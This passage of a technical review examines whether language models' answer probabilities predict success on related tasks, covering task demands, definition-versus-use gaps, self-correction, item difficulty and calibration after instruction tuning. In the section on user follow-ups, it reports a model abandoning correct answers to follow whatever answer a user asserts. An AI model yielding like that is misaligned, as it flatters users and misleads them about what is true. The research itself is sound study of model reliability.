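Models can fail in prompted formats for reasons that have little to do with the material. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,374 items about everyday physical and social facts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and "The piano is right of Ali" should be more plausible if Ali turns left than if Ali turns right. The direct method compares the probability the model gives the sentence after each context. In the prompted methods, the model rates the sentence's plausibility from 1 to 5 or chooses the context that fits it better.

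The direct method was more accurate in nearly all cases. When prompted, models commonly gave the same reply, such as "1", to every item. The scoring gave half credit for equal ratings. Without this credit, Llama-3-70B scored 59% on the rating task and MPT-7B scored 2%, although the two did about equally well by the direct method. A constant rating doesn't vary with an item's content, so the direct method's scores can't predict differences in ratings between items. People were much more consistent across the two prompted formats, with a correlation of 0.96 between their results in a pilot study.

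### Demands of the second task

Developmental psychologists call such obstacles task demands, which are features that make a task harder but have nothing to do with the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while a word problem also requires understanding the story. A young child who can add may therefore still fail the word problem.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared writing the answer with choosing between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompted judgements with direct probabilities. Models generally performed worse in the more demanding formats (writing the answer and prompted judgements), and the gap tended to be larger in smaller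 models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. One 7-billion-parameter model, tested at ten points during its training, also showed its abilities earlier in the less demanding formats.

These are differences in average performance, which don't necessarily lower the AUC. If a format makes every item harder by the same amount, the model fails more often but may still succeed on the items with the highest probabilities. The probabilities predict success less well when the added difficulty varies between items for reasons unrelated to the first task. For example, a long sentence may be harder to split in two, even if its length doesn't make the yes-or-no question harder.

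### From multiple choice to free text

When the answer options are removed from a question, the model has to produce the answer itself, without any clues the options gave. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. On such an item, a probability of 0.95 for the correct option may come from clues in the options, which would make it weak evidence that the model could write the answer unaided. Evaluators can check for this by recording the probabilities again with the question removed. The paper also reports that the ranking of several models changed significantly when they wrote free answers that were graded against a reference answer.

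The loss of accuracy differs between models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on 850 paired items about one day's news. Accuracy in free text was about 11% lower for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% lower for GPT-5 and 22% lower for GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini relied more on eliminating wrong options.

Such gaps leave the item-level question open, because they don't show whether the free-text failures fall on the questions with the lowest multiple-choice probabilities.

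### Correct definitions and incorrect use

Even when a model handles both formats well, the two tasks may require different abilities. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why we draw broad conclusions from a few exam questions. This usually works with people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a language model can go wrong in ways that people don't, a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use. The researchers call this combination of correct definition and incorrect use "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

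In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Even when the models had defined a concept correctly, they failed on 40% each of the writing and editing tasks and about 28% of the recognition tasks. The study reports the recognition failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to write lines that followed it.

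These results show that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use, but they don't measure how well definitions predict use. That would require the failure rate after wrong definitions, and only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. Even if every wrong definition had been followed by a failure in the writing task, the correctness of the definition would have predicted success with an AUC of only 0.57, because nearly all the definitions were correct. The probability of a definition might separate the items better, but the experiment didn't use probabilities.

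Task demands could also explain some of the failures. Writing a verse under constraints is harder than reciting a definition, and the researchers checked only informally that people who understand the concepts would succeed. Another of their tests is less affected by task difficulty. They had models write an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later asked the same model whether the text was an example. A contradiction means the model applied the concept differently when writing and when judging. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%.

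### The model as author and judge of an answer

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared writing and judging with probabilities, one answer at a time. The generator score is the log-odds that an answer comes next in the text, such as "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of". The judge score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when the prompt asks whether a poodle is a mammal. If both scores reflect the same knowledge, they should be correlated across answers. The table shows the correlations for Gemma-2-2B, a small base model:

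| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Answering trivia questions | – | 0.19 | – |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – |

The trivia and last-word data contain only correct answers. In the other two tasks, the correlation is much higher over all answers than over correct answers alone, because both scores tend to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among correct answers, the generator score is a weaker predictor of how firmly the model will accept the answer. Pooling different conditions can raise an AUC in the same way.

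Some of the disagreement arises because the generator score splits probability among all the words that could come next. A poodle is also a dog, a breed and a pet, so these words take probability away from "mammal". The judge's question doesn't split probability among them, so "mammal" can score low as a continuation and high as a judgement without any contradiction. Other disagreements look like real contradictions. The same model gave "fruit" the highest probability after "Olives are a kind of" but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

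The correlation also depends on the prompts. With three other pairs for the category task, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 over all answers and from 0.22 to 0.52 over the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to make the judge's ranking match the generator's more closely, which raised the category correlation to 0.94. But similar training on trivia reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma accepted as a judge from 64% to 40%, so agreement between two scores doesn't show that either is accurate.

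In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared how well the two kinds of score predict whether the model's answer is correct. On hard science questions, the length-corrected probability of Qwen2.5-7B's chosen answer had an AUC of 0.555, while the model's own true-or-false check of the same answers had an AUC of 0.886. With AUCs this far apart, the two scores can't rank the answers in nearly the same order. The true-or-false check isn't always the better predictor. On questions about common misconceptions, the answer probability of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama had an AUC of 0.562, while its check had an AUC of 0.363, which means the check tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

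### Keeping or correcting a first answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B would stand by its answers when asked to check them, and whether its second attempts would be better. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer, judged it correct or incorrect, and answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

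The researchers compared three predictors: the average log-probability of the first answer's tokens, the stated confidence, and a readout of the model's internal state. The readout is a simple classifier trained on the values that the model computes at the line break after its answer, before the text asks it to check anything. The table shows their AUCs:

| Outcome to predict | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Internal readout |
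|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges its answer correct | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.986 |
| The same, among wrong answers | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.958 |
| The model changes a wrong answer | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.921 |
| The changed answer is right | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.614 |

The answer probability predicted reasonably well whether the first answer was right (AUC 0.76). It was worse at predicting the model's own verdict (AUC 0.665), and among wrong answers it was almost no help. The first answer's correctness predicted the verdict much better (AUC 0.843). The garden-path study did not make this comparison.

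The model's verdict on a wrong answer strongly affected whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect, but only 27% of those it had judged correct. Among the answers it changed, neither the answer probability nor the stated confidence predicted which changes would succeed. These results cover only wrong first answers. Over all questions, the probability would likely be better at predicting whether the model changed an answer, because the model rarely changed right answers and these tended to have higher probabilities.

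Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether a readout trained on one task works on another. The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they used only pairs where the correct answer was "neither". A readout trained on these pairs predicted the model's verdicts on its trivia answers with an AUC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence pairs. Both readouts used the model's internal states rather than its answer probabilities, and they predicted the model's own verdict on its answer rather than whether the answer was correct.

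If the two tasks relied only on one shared signal, a readout trained on either task should work on the other. The uneven result may arise because the trivia readout combines the shared signal with features useful only for trivia. In any cross-task test, a single success or failure therefore doesn't settle whether two tasks measure the same thing. Readouts trained to predict which wrong answers the model would correct transferred poorly in both directions, with AUCs of 0.547 and 0.477.

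### Confidence after the user replies

In a conversation, what the model does with its first answer also depends on what the user says. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and then repeated each conversation with different follow-up messages:

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without offering another answer | 12 | 71 |
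| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user named. Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors that the model had repeated when asked the question again, while telling it the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. A model keeping its answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

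Tran also examined four measures that researchers often treat as interchangeable: stated confidence, the length-corrected probability of the answer, P(True), and a readout of the internal state. They came apart when the user argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how well each measure separated right from wrong answers before and after that message, on the 195 questions with a usable stated confidence both times:

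| Measure | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Answer probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Internal readout | 0.848 | 0.649 |

Before the user's message, three of the measures looked equally good and stated confidence looked nearly useless. Afterwards, stated confidence was better than the answer probability. A likely reason the answer probability became less useful is that the conversation now contains answers the model can repeat, and repeated text is probable whether or not it is true. The same formula therefore no longer measures what it did on the first answer. The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but the measures also disagreed in the other models Tran checked.

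These AUCs measure how well a score predicts whether the current answer is right, not whether the model will change it. On later behaviour, Tran cites an earlier experiment by Kumaran in which models first answered and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated answer probabilities tracked correctness. So the score that is best at finding errors may not best predict what a model will do next.

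### What a failed prediction shows

When an answer probability doesn't predict success on a second task, the main possible explanations are that the probability measures the ability poorly, that the second task adds demands of its own, and that the two tasks need different abilities. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by measuring each ability in two formats, an approach to validation that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out in 1959.

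For the garden-path sentences, they could pair the yes-or-no question with a direct measure of how probable the misreading is as text. They could pair the written paraphrase with a choice between a correct and an incorrect paraphrase, which removes the demands of writing. Each explanation then leads to a different pattern across items:

| Explanation | Do the two measures of the answer agree? | Do the two paraphrase formats agree? | Does the answer probability predict the paraphrase? |
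|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first measure | No | Yes | In neither format |
| Added demands | Yes | No | Only when the model chooses |
| Different abilities | Yes | Yes | In neither format |

Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw, such as a bias toward likely events, so the formats should differ as much as possible. Ding's experiments on abandoned readings come closest to the last row of the table, because the two measures they compared were reliable but almost unrelated across sentences.

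Amouyal and colleagues already have some of the data such a test needs. Almost all of their models handled the reordered sentences well, so the instruction to write two sentences was not a serious obstacle in itself. They could also check how consistently the score ranks the sentences, without a new experiment, by correlating the average probability from four of their eight prompts with the average from the other four. Having the models choose between two ready-made paraphrases would require new data.

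## Does the probability reflect the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the item?

A model's answer probability may predict its success on a second task because some sentences are hard for every model. On a hard sentence, any model tends to give the right answer a lower probability and to write a worse paraphrase. Probability and paraphrase quality are then correlated across sentences, even if the probability reflects nothing specific to the model that produced it.

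Suppose half of the sentences are easy and half are hard. On an easy sentence, a model has an 80% chance of giving the correct answer a high probability and, independently, an 80% chance of paraphrasing the sentence well. On a hard sentence, both chances are 20%. Within each half, the probability doesn't predict paraphrase quality (AUC 0.5). Over all the sentences, 68% of the good paraphrases and 32% of the bad ones come with a high probability, so the AUC is 0.68, close to the garden-path study's average of 0.696. If a second model had the same chances of giving the correct answer a high probability, its probabilities would also predict the quality of the first model's paraphrases with an AUC of 0.68.

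Item difficulty can affect an AUC pooled over conditions, and it can still affect one computed within a single condition. For example, two garden-path sentences with plausible objects can differ in length or in how common their verbs are. To test whether the probability reflects something about the particular model, researchers can replace it with another model's probability or compare items that are equally hard.

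### Another model's probability

In 2023 the companies behind the strongest models did not disclose answer probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) therefore used Llama 2 70B to estimate confidence in GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. The confidence score was the probability that Llama gave to its own answer to the same question. The two models' answers could differ, so the score reflected how Llama handled the question, not what GPT-4 replied.

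The table shows how well each score separated right from wrong answers, as an ordinary AUC averaged over the datasets:

| Model that answered | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 |

For GPT-4, the gain from using a weaker model's probability is tiny. The paper's main figures, a rise from 80.5% to 82.1%, are areas under the accuracy-coverage curve, not ordinary AUCs. Still, the weaker model's probability did at least as well as the stronger model's own stated confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the same questions hard. GPT-4's record of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's and 0.19 with Llama 2 13B's, and models with more similar records tended to provide better confidence estimates for each other.

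GPT-4's stated confidence was easy to outperform, however, because many of its values were tied. When the researchers added 0.1% of Llama's probability to it, enough to break the ties, the AUC rose to 0.692, higher than for either score alone. GPT-4's stated confidence must therefore have contained information that Llama's probability lacked. That information could be specific to GPT-4, or it could be a second rough estimate of difficulty, since combining two rough estimates is usually better than using one.

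A fairer comparison uses the answering model's own probabilities. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this score predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities (a measure of how widely they are spread). On trivia questions, the first model's entropy was sometimes the better predictor. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without supporting text, its own entropy had an AUC of 0.823, while the score from Llama 3 8B had 0.748, although Llama was more accurate on these questions.

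On MMLU, the second model read the actual answer and may have recognised that the answer was wrong, not just that the question was hard. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's own probabilities measure only difficulty. The trivia result suggests that these probabilities can contain information that a better-informed outsider lacks.

### Self-prediction and prediction by outsiders

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers concluded that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

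These two figures only weakly support that conclusion. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have scored about the same, and two predictors that had learned nothing would also have tied.

A general predictor, the small model Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models, predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUC of 0.890. A predictor trained only on Llama's record reached 0.857, and Llama's own P(True) reached 0.807. Much of what predicts one model's errors is therefore common to many models. But the general predictor saw the answers as well as the questions, so it could have been checking the answers.

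Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, used an outside model trained on responses from seven others to predict whether their answers were correct. Its AUC was 0.863, against 0.610 for the answering models' stated confidence. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions that some of the seven models had answered correctly and others had not. All answers to one question share its difficulty, so the predictor was using the answers themselves. An outside model may therefore predict correctness better than a model's own confidence does because it is good at checking answers.

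Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, avoided this problem by working only with questions. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using internal values from either that model or a different one as it processed the question. On full test sets, using the model's own values gave no reliable advantage. The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts the other's too.

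They therefore tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. A model's own values predicted its correctness better on factual questions, by up to 0.034 in AUC when averaged over the model's layers, but not on mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from what each model has memorised. The difficulty of a mathematical problem seems to depend more on the problem itself.

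The choice of questions probably exaggerates even this small advantage. If a classifier has learned signs that the other model will succeed, those signs favor the wrong prediction on every question where the two models' results differ. The experiment also used internal values, and a difference in those may not appear in the probability of an answer.

A related debate is whether models can predict their own behaviour, correct or not. *Looking Inward* (2024) argued that they can, using facts about themselves that outsiders can't access. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's answers to prompts predicted its own text probabilities no better than a nearly identical model would. Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each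 trained on records of the other's behaviour, predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations do.

### Items of equal difficulty

If two items are equally hard, difficulty can't explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tried to create equally hard items with simple pictures. In separate tasks, a model judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. The researchers controlled how strongly each picture favoured the right answer (its "stimulus strength") and randomly varied other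 details, such as the noise pattern or the position of the circles.

Their confidence score was the absolute difference between the logits of the two answers. With two options this ranks answers in the same order as the chosen-answer probability. They sorted the pictures into four bins by stimulus strength and estimated how much the odds of a right answer rose with each additional unit of confidence inside a bin. The results for Gemma 3 12B were:

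| Task | Odds ratio within bins | AUC of strength | AUC of confidence | AUC of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.73 | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Size | 1.70 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 1.33 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that confidence adds nothing to the prediction. The ratio of 1.73 for contrast means that if a picture has the average 87% chance of a right answer, a picture in the same bin with one more unit of confidence has a 92% chance. The bins were coarse, so strength still varied somewhat within each one, but confidence also improved the prediction when the researchers used strength itself instead of the bins (last column).

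Pictures with equal stimulus strength can still differ in difficulty, however. The model gives the same output each time it sees the same picture, so all the variation within a bin comes from differences between pictures. An unlucky noise pattern might make the fainter patch look stronger to any model. The odds ratios rule out stimulus strength as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out other features that make a picture hard for any model, because Kumaran and colleagues did not compare one model's confidence with another model's errors on the same pictures.

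The same caution applies to their test with text, in which models judged which of two cities has more people. Among pairs with similar population ratios, the odds of a right answer were 1.36 times as high with each added unit of confidence for Qwen2.5 7B, and 1.13 times as high for Gemma 3 12B. This could partly reflect the difficulty of the pairs, since famous cities may be easier for every model to compare than obscure ones with the same ratio.

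*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) comes closer to holding shared difficulty fixed. It measured each item's difficulty by the share of three other models that solved it, and computed AUC only over pairs of attempts on items with the same share. Stated confidence still had an AUC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. Three models allow only four levels of difficulty, so items at the same level could still differ a good deal in difficulty. The study also used stated confidence rather than answer probabilities, and predicted success on the same item rather than on a second task.

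A stricter test compares several answers by one model to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many answers from each of five models to mathematics and science questions. They computed four certainty scores from the token probabilities and averaged them over each response. For every model and score, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty separated right from wrong answers to the same question at near chance level.

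This shows that certainty mostly reflects how hard the question is, but the researchers measured difficulty by the same model's success rate. A question can be hard for one model and easy for the rest, so their result doesn't show how much of the difficulty models share. Their method also can't be applied directly to paraphrases, because a model has only one averaged answer probability per garden-path sentence, and that single number can't rank several paraphrases of the sentence.

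### Confidence signals that track difficulty

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, turned the question round and asked which signals from one model reveal how hard a problem is for others. They used 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC, and eight models. For each model, a problem's difficulty was the share of the other seven that got it wrong. The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty:

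| Signal from one model | All problems (HARP / E2H-AMC) | Problems it got right | Problems it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rewording | 0.532 / 0.557 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Variety of meanings in repeated answers | 0.509 / 0.508 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Length of solution | 0.573 / 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Average token entropy | 0.236 / 0.262 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

Inconsistency is the share of answer pairs that don't match when the model answers seven rewordings of a problem. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to the original wording. On the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no readable answer. Of the 21 pairs, 4 matched, so its inconsistency was 0.81. Three quarters of the models got this problem wrong.

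The column for problems that a model got right matters most here. Even among those problems, one model's signals can track which ones are hard for other models. So if the probability predicts correctness on paraphrases of items the model answered correctly, it adds information beyond whether the original answer was right, but that information may not be specific to the model.

The weak correlations for token entropy don't rule out that the answer probability reflects the item's difficulty. Bao and colleagues averaged entropy over every token of a worked solution, including formatting and ordinary wording. They didn't test the probability of the answer alone, such as the probability of "no" in the garden-path study. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between an item's difficulty and the average stated confidence of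 several small models.

### A regression to separate the explanations

For a given model and target task, researchers could separate the two explanations with a logistic regression. For the garden-path sentences it would be:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b·xᵢ + c·dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model paraphrases sentence i correctly, xᵢ is the log-odds of the probability it gives the correct answer, and dᵢ is the share of other models that fail to paraphrase the sentence. The coefficient b measures how strongly the model's own probability predicts a correct paraphrase among sentences that are equally hard for the other models. If b is 0, the probability predicts the paraphrase only because it reflects shared difficulty. If b is 0.5, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.73, one unit of log-odds, multiplies the odds of a correct paraphrase by 1.65.

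The records from the garden-path study should be enough for this analysis, since difficulty can be estimated for each model from the results of some 29 others. Any one model may have failed on only a few sentences, which would make its b imprecise, so a combined estimate over all models would be more useful. The combined estimate would need a separate baseline for each model, to keep differences in overall ability from affecting it. When *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pooled the attempts of many AI agents, a score that treated every task as equally hard still had an AUC of 0.715, because it reflected which agents were stronger.

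Errors in the difficulty estimate are a more serious problem, because they leave some of the real difficulty uncontrolled. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at r = 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. The reliability of the eight-model estimate, calculated with the standard formula 2r / (1 + r), is therefore about 0.92 on E2H-AMC and 0.68 on HARP.

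Suppose that a model's probability and its success on a second task each have a correlation of −0.7 with an item's true difficulty and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.49. Controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty would reduce this to 0, but a measure with a reliability of 0.92 would leave 0.07, and one with a reliability of 0.68 would leave 0.23. A researcher could mistake that 0.23 for knowledge specific to the model.

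Adding a second model's answer probability to the regression helps separate a model's own knowledge from item difficulty. If both probabilities get about the same coefficient, the remaining effect is probably due to difficulty that the regression doesn't control for. If the model's own probability keeps a clearly larger coefficient for most pairs of models, there is much stronger evidence that it reflects something specific to each model.

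Even then, the regression separates what is specific to a model from what it shares with others, not knowledge from ignorance. Most models have presumably learned that "washed" needs no object, and because they share this knowledge, the difficulty term would absorb it. A value of b near 0 would therefore not show that the model understands nothing about the sentence.

A positive b wouldn't show self-knowledge either, if self-knowledge means monitoring what one knows. A model might misread the deer sentence in its own way, and the misreading could both lower the probability of "no" and make its paraphrase wrong, without the model representing its own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that predict their own behaviour. Such a model might work out the answer it would give and then read the requested property off that answer. This would give it an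 advantage over outsiders without requiring it to represent its own thinking.

### Uses of a difficulty signal

Someone who only wants to know which paraphrases to check first doesn't need to know whether the probability reflects the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the sentence. If low probabilities mark the hard sentences, and the model fails more often on hard sentences, checking those first will find more errors. The probability could even come from a different model, which helps when the company behind the first one doesn't disclose its probabilities.

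A difficulty signal can also guide how much computation to use. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 answers, and generated only 17.6% as many tokens.

A stronger model may also fail on the hardest problems, so sending it those isn't always the best use of it. On E2H-AMC, Bao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 beat the average of two smaller models by 33 percentage points on the hardest group of problems and by 46 points on the next hardest. On the easiest group it did 6 points worse. They therefore tried sending a stronger model only the problems with intermediate consistency under rewording. With a target of sending at most 20% of problems, a system built on Phi-4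 reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% when the problems were chosen at random. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over random choice was only 0.3 points.

Shared difficulty doesn't help predict errors that only one model makes. In experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, two models of similar size differed in correctness on a fifth to a quarter of the questions. A score that measured only shared difficulty would be the same for both models on each of these questions, so it couldn't show which model was wrong.

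## What instruction tuning changes

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share a network and most of their training, so researchers can compare them to see how the extra training changes answer probabilities. Most of this research concerns calibration, which tuning usually makes worse. There is less evidence about the AUC, which matters more for predicting success on a second task.

### How tuning can ruin calibration and spare the AUC

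Suppose a base model answers questions with two options and is perfectly calibrated. It gives a quarter of its answers a probability of 0.6, a quarter 0.7, a quarter 0.8 and a quarter 0.9. Tuning then triples the log-odds of every answer, which doesn't change the answers themselves:

| Share of answers that are right | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
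| 70% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.17 because the model becomes overconfident at every level. The AUC stays at 0.67 because the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Someone who knew that the log-odds had been tripled could restore the calibration by dividing them by three.

The AUC does fall if different scores become tied. If software rounded the last column to one decimal place, the top two groups would both have 1.0, and the AUC would drop to 0.65. Xie and colleagues also created ties by retrieving only the 20 most probable tokens and counting all others as 0. When a model judged its own answer and "No" was not among those 20, the normalised probability of "Yes" was exactly 1, regardless of how far "No" was below the cut-off.

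The AUC can also change because items change places. Even uniform sharpening can cause this if there are more than two options. Squaring probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 has the same effect as doubling all the logits:

| Item | Probabilities before | Highest before | Highest after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

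The first item has the higher top probability before sharpening but the lower one afterward. Its top two options are close in probability, and sharpening barely widens that gap, while the second item's top option is well ahead of both others. If the model is right on the first item and wrong on the second, sharpening makes a correctly ranked pair incorrectly ranked. Real tuning also changes some answers more than others, rather than multiplying all logits by one number. It changes which answers are right too, so the tuned model's AUC is computed over a different set of correct and incorrect answers.

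### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect widely known. It showed that calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after training that included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had described a similar effect. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu et al., 2025) cites both for the finding that RLHF can "collapse" a model's probabilities onto a few outputs. It also lists the Kadavath paper among the studies that used temperature, a constant that divides all the logits, to recover calibration. To the extent that one constant repairs the probabilities, tuning has mainly sharpened them, as in the first table.

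Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

The evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers working with open ones. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their tuned versions on MMLU. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the conversational format. The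 averages over the six models are:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The paper reports that instruction tuning changed accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and raised calibration error by 13.1 points (it writes both as percentages), which roughly tripled the error. Using the chat template added another 2.7 points to the error. The increase from tuning varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma model.

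When asked whether an answer was correct, models also assigned the same answer a higher probability of being correct if it appeared in their own turn rather than the user's. On average, P(True) was 15.8 points higher and stated percentages were 18.1 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

If that move lowered every score by a similar amount on the log-odds scale, it would improve calibration without changing the ranking. We can't tell from calibration error whether this happened. Plaut and colleagues, who also measured ranking, found that chat models' probabilities were miscalibrated but still predicted correctness.

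### Different kinds of tuning

Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training that don't all affect probabilities in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on examples of good replies, rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in the examples, which favours calibration. Reinforcement learning rewards the better answer, so it pushes the model to put more and more probability on that answer, even if it is only slightly better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and widens the probability gap between the preferred reply and the other.

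Xie and colleagues tested this reasoning by training Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data. The model had already been instruction-tuned, with reinforcement learning as the last step. Four of their seven tests had fixed answer labels, and for these they used the label's normalised probability. For the other three, they used the model's yes-or-no judgement of its own answer.

| Further training | AUC, all seven tests | AUC, four label tests | Calibration error, all seven |
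|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved both calibration error and AUC. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that the other two methods, reinforcement learning and DPO, made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell with both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and an overconfident score. On average, AUC hardly changed with reinforcement learning and fell slightly with DPO, but some individual tests changed more. With DPO, AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on school maths problems and rose from 0.809 to 0.850 on sentence completion.

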